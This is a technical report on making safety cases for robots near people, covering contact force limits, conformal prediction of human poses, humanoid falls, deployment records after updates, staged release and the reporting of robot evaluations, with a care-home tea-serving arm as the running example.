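ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, introduced limits for contact with 29 points on the body. They are now in Annex M of ISO 10218-2. The annex is only guidance, but the standard requires companies that build such applications to measure the forces and pressures. These are some of the limits, as DGUV lists them:

| Body region | Force when clamped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure when clamped |
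|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110 to 130 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180 to 190 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |

A contact has to stay within both the pressure limit and the force limit. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, and the force limit for broad or padded surfaces.

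The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed on 100 people's bodies until the pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds were at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, note that the participants in the pain study were healthy adults. Frail residents may need lower limits.

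Zanella and colleagues also show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They model a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the person's tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part move at the same speed, and the tissue has absorbed the remaining energy. The highest safe speed is then

v = F / √(kμ), with μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

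where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the tissue, and m₁ and m₂ the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

For a robot arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg and a person's forearm with an effective mass of 2 kg, the speed limit is about 1.3 metres a second. If the forearm is trapped against a table, it can't recoil and the lower force limit applies, so the safe speed drops to 0.34 metres a second. For a trapped face, the safe speed is 0.10 metres a second.

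A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to use the limit for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot that can tell, and that poses no risk of clamping, could often move more than ten times as fast. But a camera system that recognises body parts may be learned, and the safety case would then depend on a learned component. The tea-serving arm could instead move at 0.10 metres a second. It would take eight seconds to cover the last 80 cm, which hardly matters for 40 cups a day.

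The speed limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the robot's effective mass. ISO/TS 15066 estimates this as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts, but the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. In some postures it is higher than the estimate, so the calculated speed limit is too high to be safe.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the method to a factory robot with learned components. It calculates a peak kinetic energy of 0.295 joules in the zone where the robot slows down near people, which is below the thresholds it uses of 0.49 joules for a hand and 1.6 joules for the torso. Developers can reduce the energy further by lowering a speed limit in the robot's basic controls, without retraining. The analysis covers only the hands, arms and torso, the parts most likely to be exposed in that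 workplace, so it would not support a claim about the face.

### Thumm and colleagues: predicting where a person will be

Designers who follow ISO 13855 must assume that a person may suddenly move towards the robot at full speed. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a prediction from camera images and estimates how often a wrong prediction would let the robot hit someone.

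The system works in four steps:

1. A neural network finds 13 of the person's joints in the images from two cameras and estimates how uncertain each position is. The system combines the two views into positions in space.
2. A second network uses the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, to predict the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds.
3. Conformal prediction, a statistical method explained below, sets the radius of a sphere around each predicted joint. The system joins neighbouring spheres and adds the thickness of the body to mark out where each body part could be.
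4. A safety layer called SARA shield takes the robot's next short movement and adds a braking movement to a complete stop. It approves the pair only if the robot would stay clear of every marked region until it has stopped. Otherwise the robot carries out the last braking movement that SARA shield approved.

The robot starts at rest, and every approved movement ends in a stop, so it always has an approved way to stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a version of SARA shield that also permits contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below injury thresholds. Thumm and colleagues used only the stricter rule.

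Neural networks often estimate their own uncertainty poorly. Conformal prediction corrects this using recordings held out from training. For each recording, the researchers divide the actual error by the network's estimated uncertainty. Suppose they have 99 of these scores and the 95th smallest is 2.5. If the network now estimates an uncertainty of 2 cm for a wrist, the sphere gets a radius of 2.5 × 2 cm = 5 cm.

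A new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places among the 99 old ones. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, and the wrist has at least a 95% chance of being inside the sphere. This holds even for a poor network, because larger errors produce larger spheres. But the new situation has to come from the same mix of people and movements as the recordings.

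Thumm and colleagues chose spheres meant to contain each joint 99.99% of the time, instead of 95%. In their tests, joints were outside their spheres 0.016% of the time, somewhat more than the intended 0.01%. Each prediction contains 130 spheres, so the chance that at least one joint is outside its sphere is much higher.

### From failed predictions to a PFH

Thumm and colleagues count a dangerous failure when the robot touches the person during a movement that SARA shield approved. This can happen only if the prediction failed, meaning that at least one joint was outside its sphere. The probability of a dangerous failure in one cycle is therefore the probability of a failed prediction times the probability of contact when a prediction has failed. Multiplying by the number of cycles gives

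PFH = cycles per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(contact, given that it failed).

SARA shield checks a movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The researchers used Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movements, to estimate an upper bound of 1.3% on the probability of a failed prediction.

To estimate the probability of contact, they replayed the failed predictions around a simulated robot that was picking up and placing objects. They used 2.65 × 10¹¹ random positions and orientations of the person, and four led to contact during an approved movement. The upper bound on the probability is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, so

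PFH ≤ 900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Each of the two bounds has a confidence of 99.9995%, which gives 99.999% for the result.

**Overlapping samples.** Each test sample contains 50 poses, and the next sample contains 49 of the same ones. If one prediction fails, the next probably fails too, so the samples are worth fewer independent ones. Thumm and colleagues divide the number of samples N by a measure of how long failures persist:

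effective N = N / 2L, with L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …).

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between failures in neighbouring samples, ρ₂ the correlation two samples apart, and so on. The formula has an extra factor of 2 because the data set contains each recording twice, as two interleaved series of images. If 100,000 samples include 500 failures and L is 10, the effective numbers are 5,000 samples and 25 failures. The failure rate is still 0.5%, but its 95% upper bound rises from 0.54% to 0.70%.

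The researchers compared four ways of marking out where the person could be:

| Method | Typical (median) volume | Upper bound on failed predictions | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on PFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed of 2 m/s, from ISO 13855 | 0.686 m³ | 0.29% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0.05% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal, a threshold for each joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
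| The network's own uncertainty, without conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 18% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

A smaller volume lets the robot work closer to people. Without conformal calibration, however, the bound is one dangerous failure in about 62 hours.

### Why this PFH is not enough for level d

Thumm and colleagues call a PFH below 10⁻⁶ necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable structure, automatic checks for faults, and measures against common causes and software errors. Their system has a single channel, so one faulty camera or computer could disable the protection. ISO 10218 accepts a robot without a required structure only if its PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than half the PFH they achieved.

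Their figure also leaves out hardware failures. For the total to stay below 10⁻⁶, the cameras, computer and brakes together could add only 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is a level e requirement. The version with one threshold would leave much more room for hardware failures, but its volume would be about 4.6 times as large.

The result applies to one simulated workplace, where a person is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. A resident waiting for tea, by contrast, may well sit within the arm's reach all afternoon. If someone were in the path for 23 minutes an hour, the bound would be roughly ten times as high, which corresponds to level b.

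The human data are a more serious weakness. All the test recordings show one person, and the calibration used half the recordings of another. The correction for overlapping samples can't show how predictions would differ for someone with a tremor or a walking frame. The 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements don't help, because they replay the same 436 failed predictions about 600 million times each. The researchers also removed movements faster than 2 metres a second, so the tests leave out the fastest grabs and flinches.

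The system includes a monitor for unfamiliar poses, but the monitor removed only two of the 436 failures and none of the four contacts. It mainly reduced interruptions, because the system can fall back on an earlier prediction when an image looks unusual. Prediction is also slower than the cameras, taking 66 milliseconds on a powerful computer while a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees and more varied data to future work.

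The method is still valuable because it converts the errors of a learned camera system into the unit that the standards use. For the tea-serving arm, the developers could add such a system to make contact rare, and base the safety claim on a speed and force limit that works without cameras. If the camera system made an error and the arm touched a resident, the limit would keep the contact to a slow push.

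### Tasks that require contact

A robot that dresses, lifts or injects people can't use a rule that forbids contact. The force limits don't fit these tasks either. A person who weighs 60 kg needs about 590 newtons of support. The limits for clamped contact would allow a robot to apply 210 newtons with one arm under the back and 220 with the other under the thighs, which together are too little to lift the person. Yet a much higher force could be harmless if the arms were wide and padded.

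In other tasks, the limits permit too much. A robot pulling a sleeve over someone's arm could stay below the 150 newtons allowed at the elbow and still injure a stiff shoulder, because the limits cover pressing on tissue, not twisting a joint. A needle can pierce skin with far less than the 160 newtons allowed on a forearm. Zanella and colleagues point out that current standards contain little about sustained contact, which can strain joints and muscles without any collision.

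Developers of these robots need limits designed for the task, such as a maximum torque on the shoulder, and evidence that those limits suit the patients. They also need a safe way to interrupt the task. Aletta can release its needle, but a robot that lifts patients needs a safety function that can lower them gently.

### Harms that a force limit does not prevent

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 conference whether a force-limited robot handling a knife would be acceptable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* says that sharp, thermal, electrical and chemical hazards all need their own criteria.

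The tea-serving arm could scald a resident without touching them, by tipping the cup. The developers could add a thermometer that blocks the hand-over when the tea is too hot. This would be another simple safety function whose failure rate they could calculate. The claim about the arm already covers only lukewarm drinks, but without this check it depends on the kitchen staff to get the temperature right.

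If the arm also delivered medicine, it could gently hand a resident someone else's tablets. A scanner could compare the label with the resident's wristband, but it wouldn't detect tablets in the wrong packet. Ordinary tea can also be dangerous for a resident who has trouble swallowing. No sensor on the arm can measure this danger, so the safety case needs evidence that the care home's records are correct and that the robot acts on them.

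### Robots that fall when they stop

Most industrial robots become safe when they lose power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens describe an emergency stop in which two switches cut the power. The switches have a PFH of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, and the whole function has a PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which is better than level e requires.

A walking humanoid that loses power falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep its balance, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a certified type of light curtain and safety controller, but the safety case still depends on the robot's own balancing policy to keep it upright during a stop, and nobody has established a PFH for that policy.

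The researchers interrupted the robot's wireless connection 12 times, in four different ways, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With no falls in 12 stops, the 95% upper bound on its chance of falling is 22% per stop. They estimate the longest response to the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walks almost 1.8 metres, and the cell measured only 3 metres by 1.5.

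Stopping a humanoid robot abruptly can make it fall. If it has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate whether the robot could stop safely from its current position. They simulated stops from many moments in a task and concentrated on those where success was uncertain. In service, the monitor triggers a stop before the robot reaches a position from which it would probably fall. This may prevent many falls, but Ding and colleagues note that a learned monitor doesn't supply the missing probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

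A falling humanoid can do far more damage than a slow-moving arm. An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 630 joules, nearly 400 times the 1.6-joule threshold for the torso in the factory study. Makers are trying mechanical solutions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid will collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance. Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases instead of legs.

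ISO's planned standard for self-balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a committee draft. A care home that wanted a robot to serve tea today could make a much stronger safety case for an arm on a stable base than for a legged robot. Staff would have to keep residents far enough from a legged robot that it couldn't fall on them, and at that distance it couldn't hand them a cup.

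## What can records from deployed robots add, and do they survive a change of model?

Robots in service perform far more operations than robots in tests, and they meet situations that testers did not think to stage. But their makers mostly publish operating hours and output, not hazardous events. After an update, the old version's record supports a claim about the new one only if there is good reason to believe the new one is no worse. Even then, the new version needs its own record, which developers can build by releasing it in stages.

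### What deployment shows that tests miss

The targeted tests of the tea-serving arm missed the case of a resident standing up during a hand-over, which caused three collisions in every 10,000 hand-overs. A hundred arms in service, each making 40 hand-overs a day, would have about one such collision a day. The developers would learn of the problem within days if somebody reported the collisions.

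That requirement is often not met. In a test, the developers know the conditions and examine every outcome. In a care home, nobody may record that a sleeve hid the wrist, and a resident may not mention a bruise. The developers then know how many hand-overs the arms made, but not under what conditions or how many hazardous events occurred.

### What robot makers have published

Several makers have released figures for humanoid robots in factories. Two sets cover robots made by the American company Figure AI and appear in its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* and Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). The others appear in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) and Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid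 robot for factory logistics*.

| Robot and task | Exposure | Success rate | Interventions | People within reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | Over 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts | Target above 99% per shift, no result given | Target zero per shift, no count given | Not stated | Figure AI |
| Figure 03, sorting packages on a livestream | 8 hours, about 3 seconds a package | Unclear | None, according to the company | Unclear | Tech Times |
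| Leju's Kuavo, loading parts for wheel bearings | About 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts | Above 98% | Unclear | People move about the workshop, distance unclear | City News Service |
| Xiaomi's humanoid, feeding nuts on a car line | 3 hours in March 2026, or about 140 cycles | 90.2%, then 98% by July | Unknown | Unclear | Chip.pl |
| Humanoid's HMND 01 Alpha, moving containers at Siemens | Over 8 hours at 60 moves an hour | Above 90% | Unclear | Worked alongside staff, distance unclear | Verdict |

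These figures measure output, and none is a rate of hazardous events. Their denominators also differ. Figure AI counts a cycle as a success only if the robot loads all three sheet-metal parts correctly, while the Siemens rate is for picking up and placing containers.

The BMW record is the most useful of these for a safety case because it is long and gives both hours and operations. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles. That is also the number of injury-free hand-overs needed to support the claim that the tea-serving arm causes fewer than one injury in 10,000 hand-overs. To make the same claim about cycles of the BMW robots, Figure AI would have to show that nobody was hurt and that somebody was within reach in every cycle, but it mentions neither in its account.

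The 1,250 hours, which came from two robots according to Assembly Magazine (2025), are few by the standards of safety engineering. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes the railway standard EN 50129, which recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience and documentation of even minor changes for its two highest safety integrity levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4. Even a million hours without a dangerous failure would show only, at 95% confidence, a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 1, so a record of that length still needs other evidence beside it.

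Makers' descriptions of a deployment also need checking. In February 2025, Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was already working for BMW. BMW told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had operated at the plant only in off-hours, to practise picking up and placing parts. If the 1,250 hours include such practice, the robot probably spent some of that time with fewer people nearby.

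Some robots work where nobody can reach them. For example, Mint reports that Agility's humanoids at an auto-parts factory are inside a Plexiglas cage. Records of their work there can show how reliably they do the task, but provide almost no evidence about contact with people.

In October 2026, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT proposed a measure called Worken. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, it multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark. The formula does not count collisions with people. Ten robots that each work 100 hours at 90% of the benchmark would score 900 with or without a collision.

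### Incidents without exposure

Two incidents involving humanoid robots went viral in 2026. One robot kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another danced out of control in a restaurant. Makers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

Nobody can calculate a rate from these two incidents without knowing how many hours humanoids spent near the public in that period. A million hours would mean one incident per 500,000 hours, while 10,000 hours would mean one per 5,000. City News Service gives an expected rise in Chinese shipments from about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, but these figures don't show how many hours the robots spend near the public, because a shipped robot may stand in a laboratory or behind a barrier. The number of incidents is uncertain too, because a kick at a public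 show is much more likely to end up on video than a bruise in a warehouse.

The makers' statement has the same weakness. Three million hours near people without a serious injury would show a rate below one per million hours, but 3,000 hours without one would be compatible with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. The statement also depends on employers reporting injuries to the maker.

Some industries have mandatory reporting. In aviation, operators must report severe incidents as well as accidents, and investigators analyse them (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). In the United States, makers of medical devices such as Aletta must report deaths and serious injuries, and federal regulators collect reports of driverless car crashes.

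For AI-controlled robots more broadly, Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* proposes a "deployment-evidence card" for research papers. Researchers would state how long they ran the robot, how many trials they made, how often and in what way people intervened, and what they did not measure. Where possible, Ando wants this evidence to come from time-stamped robot data and standardised incident records, because people's later recollections are less reliable. The card would be a norm for researchers and would not oblige companies to report injuries.

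### How interventions hide failures

Figure AI defined an intervention at BMW as a person pausing or resetting the robot. Without the number of interventions, a reader can't distinguish the robot's own reliability from that of the robot and its supervisor combined.

Interventions can fall while the risk to people rises. Before an update, the tea-serving arm might head for a wrist 100 times a month, and carers might stop it 90 times. After the update, it might do so only 50 times, but the carers have come to trust it and stop it only 25 times. Interventions have fallen by 72%, but unstopped approaches have risen from 10 to 25. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on trends in disengagements, the self-driving industry's term for interventions.

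Developers can try to work out what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. An analyst has to simulate the alternative from data recorded before the intervention, and the result depends on the simulator, including how it models other people's reactions.

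Some human help never appears in the count. Ando's examples include an operator who rewrites the robot's instructions after it misinterprets them, and a facilities manager who negotiates access before every run. Another site may have nobody to do this work.

### What the old record is worth after an update

A record from a deployed robot covers one version of a policy, on one body, in one setting. Ando notes that even a new prompt can change when a robot acts and how often it stops unnecessarily. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that standard statistical methods require evidence to be collected from scratch after any change to the system or its use.

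In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much reliability an assessor can claim for a new system that is probably better than the old one. They assume that both systems do the same job in the same environment, and use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse.

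| Failure-free demands on the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the assessor's doubt about whether the new system is worse matters most, because a worse system might fail every time. Ten successes make that very unlikely. An assessor who knew nothing about the old system and started with a uniform prior would still expect a failure probability of 8% after ten successes, so the old record helps a lot at first. But no number of successes brings the worst case below 0.1%, the limit for the old system. An assessor could go lower by assigning some probability to the old system having no faults, but there is little basis for that with a learned policy.

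Littlewood and colleagues show that using the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one example, the old system has an expected failure probability of one in 1,000, and the new one then completes 10,000 demands without a failure. Reusing the old distribution gives the new system an expected failure probability of about 0.8 in 10,000, but the expected value could be as high as 1.4 in 10,000. This is because an improvement can turn a system that would have failed the test into one just good enough to pass, so passing is weaker evidence of reliability than this method assumes.

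More good experience with the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In an example from Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, this begins after about 500 million failure-free demands on the old version. The assessor has some doubt that the new version is better, and in the worst case all of that doubt concerns the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not. Each further success of the old version makes that possibility more likely.

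A stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement, avoids this. The assessor has the same confidence φ that the new version is no worse, however good the old one really was. If the old version has an extremely long failure-free record, and the new one has completed n operations without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most p is at least

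φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where ε is a stricter target that the assessor already had some confidence both versions would meet. With no operations of the new version, the formula gives φ. For the tea-serving arm, p is one injury in 10,000 hand-overs, and the stricter target could be one in 100,000. An assessor who is 90% confident in the update would need about 8,300 injury-free hand-overs to reach 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 for a new arm with no history.

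The assumption is reasonable for an update that adds an independent protective stop, because the new version should fail only where the old one did. It is much harder to justify for a retrained policy. Retraining might teach the arm to recognise sleeves but make it worse at noticing walking frames. Even a targeted fix may not work, as Waymo found when its cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to stop them doing so.

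Moving an unchanged system to a new setting raises a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises the assessor's confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%, and a longer winter record would add little.

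A care company that moves its robot arm to a second home could use this method, provided it has evidence that the new residents are no harder to serve. The study does not cover software updates.

### How much detail the records need

In an August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examine logs that record when software failed but not how. Their example is a monitor that approves or rejects a self-driving car's planned movements. It can err by rejecting a safe movement or approving a dangerous one. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most one error in about 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in an upper limit on its error rate.

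Ignoring the type of error makes no difference while the monitor makes no errors, but it can make a large difference after just one. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then an error. Restoring 95% confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the analysis ignores the type of error, and about 10 trillion if it takes the type into account. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough to restore that confidence.

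A simplified example with the tea-serving arm's protective stop shows why. A good stop errs in one hand-over in 10,000, almost always by stopping unnecessarily, and misses a wrist in only one hand-over in a billion. A bad stop errs in one hand-over in 1,000, and half of its errors are missed wrists. A hand-over with the bad stop is therefore ten times as likely as one with the good stop to produce a log entry that reads "error", and 500,000 times as likely to produce one that reads "missed wrist".

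If the log doesn't contain the types, Salako and Muhammad advise assessors to repeat the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest confidence that results. Their example of a more detailed log includes the software version, driving conditions and monitor's input for each decision, and analysts later add whether the decision was correct. Their analysis leaves out near misses and severity, and applies only between significant updates. The error rates are illustrative, so the study does not show how many accidents such a monitor would allow.

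### Releasing a robot in stages

Developers who can't show a very low failure rate before release may still be able to justify a small release for a short time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this reasoning for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, but tests before certification might provide only about 1,000, too few to predict a type's safety over its whole life. But at first regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the next six months. If those aircraft fly safely, their record supports a larger fleet in the following six months.

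Bishop and colleagues calculate how far ahead such a record can support a prediction. In one example, the assessor is 92% confident before release that the system has no dangerous faults. After any number of operations without an accident, the assessor can be 95% confident that there will be none in the next five times as many.

The worst case is a system of middling quality, because a very bad one would probably have had an accident already and a very good one is unlikely to have one soon. A fault that causes an average of 0.36 accidents in a period as long as the operation so far has a 70% chance of having caused none yet, and an 83% chance of causing at least one in the next five such periods. Multiplying these two probabilities together and by the assessor's 8% doubt gives a risk of just under 5%.

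A growing fleet uses up its permitted operations faster. Five robots working for 24 months collect 120 robot-months of records, which support another 600 robot-months of operation. Those five robots could work for ten more years, but if the maker adds ten robots a month, the fleet will use up the 600 robot-months in about ten months. If the maker adds only three a month for the first year, they will last more than 15 months.

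Bishop and colleagues don't expect developers of cars that rely on machine learning and drive on ordinary roads to have much confidence that the cars have no dangerous faults. Their approximation for the first test vehicles is that, if the assessor is 80% confident in a very low accident rate, each accident-free car-month gives 90% confidence in three more. One car in the first month could become three in the second and nine in the third. After three months without an accident, the cars would have completed 13 car-months, enough to support another 39, or just over four months with nine cars.

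A care company could introduce tea-serving arms in the same way. But this would show only a 90% chance of no accident in the next stage, a much weaker claim than one injury in 10,000 hand-overs. An update would also restart the count, unless the developers could justify one of the assumptions about improvement.

The first users face the greatest uncertainty. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of new airliner types. Nine in ten have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but one in ten averages one accident per 100 flights. A passenger on a newly certified type, not knowing which kind it is, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on that flight. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the type is a bad one, and both fall as the type flies without accidents.

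### Does safety-critical software have to be ultra-reliable?

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues that a fleet can have few accidents over its lifetime even if nobody can show a very low failure rate at the start. Engineers can remove a software fault from every unit once they have found it. If the software has N dangerous faults, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is at most

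N × p(accident) / p(fix),

where p(accident) is the chance that a failure causes an accident and p(fix) is the chance that engineers successfully repair the fault after a failure. The failure rate doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects how soon a fault causes failures but not how many failures it takes to get the fault repaired.

In Bishop's aircraft example, there is one dangerous fault, engineers repair it after one failure in ten on average, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals are ten failures and 0.01 accidents if the fleet is grounded during every repair. If the aircraft keep flying and each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Over five years of sales, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion flight hours, compared with 100 per billion without repairs.

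Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept such arguments at the time, and that early users could face a higher risk than the lifetime average. Bishop suggested that the argument might be more acceptable as support for a primary claim that the critical parts of the software have no faults.

Robot developers would have trouble with the formula because a learned policy may have many dangerous weaknesses. If a policy has 1,000, half of all failures lead to a successful repair and one failure in ten injures someone, the upper limit is 200 injuries. Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses, which Bishop's model excludes. But the formula shows two ways to reduce injuries. A protective stop lowers the chance that a failure hurts someone, and detailed records of interventions raise the chance of a repair by helping engineers find the weakness.

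## What should an evaluation of a robot report?

An evaluation used in a safety case should report how many operations the robot performed, under which conditions and with how much human help. It should count the hazardous events of each severity and give an upper bound on the rate of every class of injury, including those that never occurred. Most research papers on robot manipulation report much less, and some give a success rate without the number of trials.

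### What papers report now

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on learned control of robot hands with several fingers. Of these, 98 define success, but only 70 give the number of trials. Among the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 don't give the number of trials. Where papers list trials per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. The true reporting rates may be somewhat higher, because Abuelsamen may have overlooked some figures.

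Definitions of success vary widely. For a successful grasp, one paper requires the robot to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another requires half a second in simulation.

Robot evaluations report confidence intervals less often than trial counts. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers that follow standard practice in testing large vision-language-action policies. None reported confidence intervals or a paired comparison, and most used 10 to 20 trials per condition.

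Evaluations also often omit descriptions of starting conditions and failures, as Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) observed in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies a reporting checklist to OpenVLA, a well-known robot policy. OpenVLA's developers reported their evaluation trials, but not the robot's running time or the number of resets, and they did not report the causes of failure systematically.

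### How many claimed improvements could be noise?

With 10 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials are needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

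| Purpose | Trials needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one success rate to within about 10 points | 100 | *RoboLab*; Abuelsamen |
| Detect a 20-point difference between two policies, using matched starting conditions | 57 per policy | Abuelsamen |
| Detect the difference between 60% and 70% | 356 per policy | Gao and colleagues |

The two comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and use the usual 5% significance level. The figure of 57 also assumes that the policies get different results in 30% of the matched pairs. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. For one small difference seen on a real robot, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) estimates that even an ideal test would need about 500 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *FailBench* (2026) notes that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials.

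Simulation benchmarks allow more trials, but many claims based on them are still uncertain. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined claims that a new policy had beaten the previous best. The published scores were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, and 19.7% on SimplerEnv. The share was 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer teams have published results there and the scores are further apart.

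An evaluation that compares two policies on the same scenes should report the result for each scene, because the same totals can be stronger or weaker evidence that one policy is better. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 simulated scenes and a new one succeeds in 490. If the new policy succeeds wherever the old one did and in five more scenes, equally good policies would produce a result that favorable to the new one about 3% of the time. If the two policies fail in entirely different scenes, the new one succeeds in 15 scenes where the old one fails and fails in 10 where the old one succeeds. Equally good policies would produce a result at least that favorable to the new one 21% of the time.

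### What Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend

Many current proposals build on the 2024 recommendations by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who work at the Toyota Research Institute and Cornell University. They advise researchers to

- define success in detail before the trials, and have somebody else score them;
- give every policy the same starting conditions, for example by overlaying a photograph of the earlier scene on the camera image;
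- alternate between policies in one session without telling the scorer which is running;
- report counts as well as percentages, with a statistical analysis;
- describe common and surprising failures.

Their own experience shows how a vague definition of success leads to disagreement. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and put down the cup, which tipped over. Two considered this a failure and the third a success.

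Matching the starting conditions helped the researchers notice a change in the laboratory. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight trials from the same starting conditions. Moving the furniture in a care home could have a similar effect on the tea-serving arm.

They also recommend a list of yes-or-no questions for the scorer, including whether the robot collided with anything. They used one for three policies that flip and serve a pancake. The last column here adds the one-sided 95% upper bound on the collision rate:

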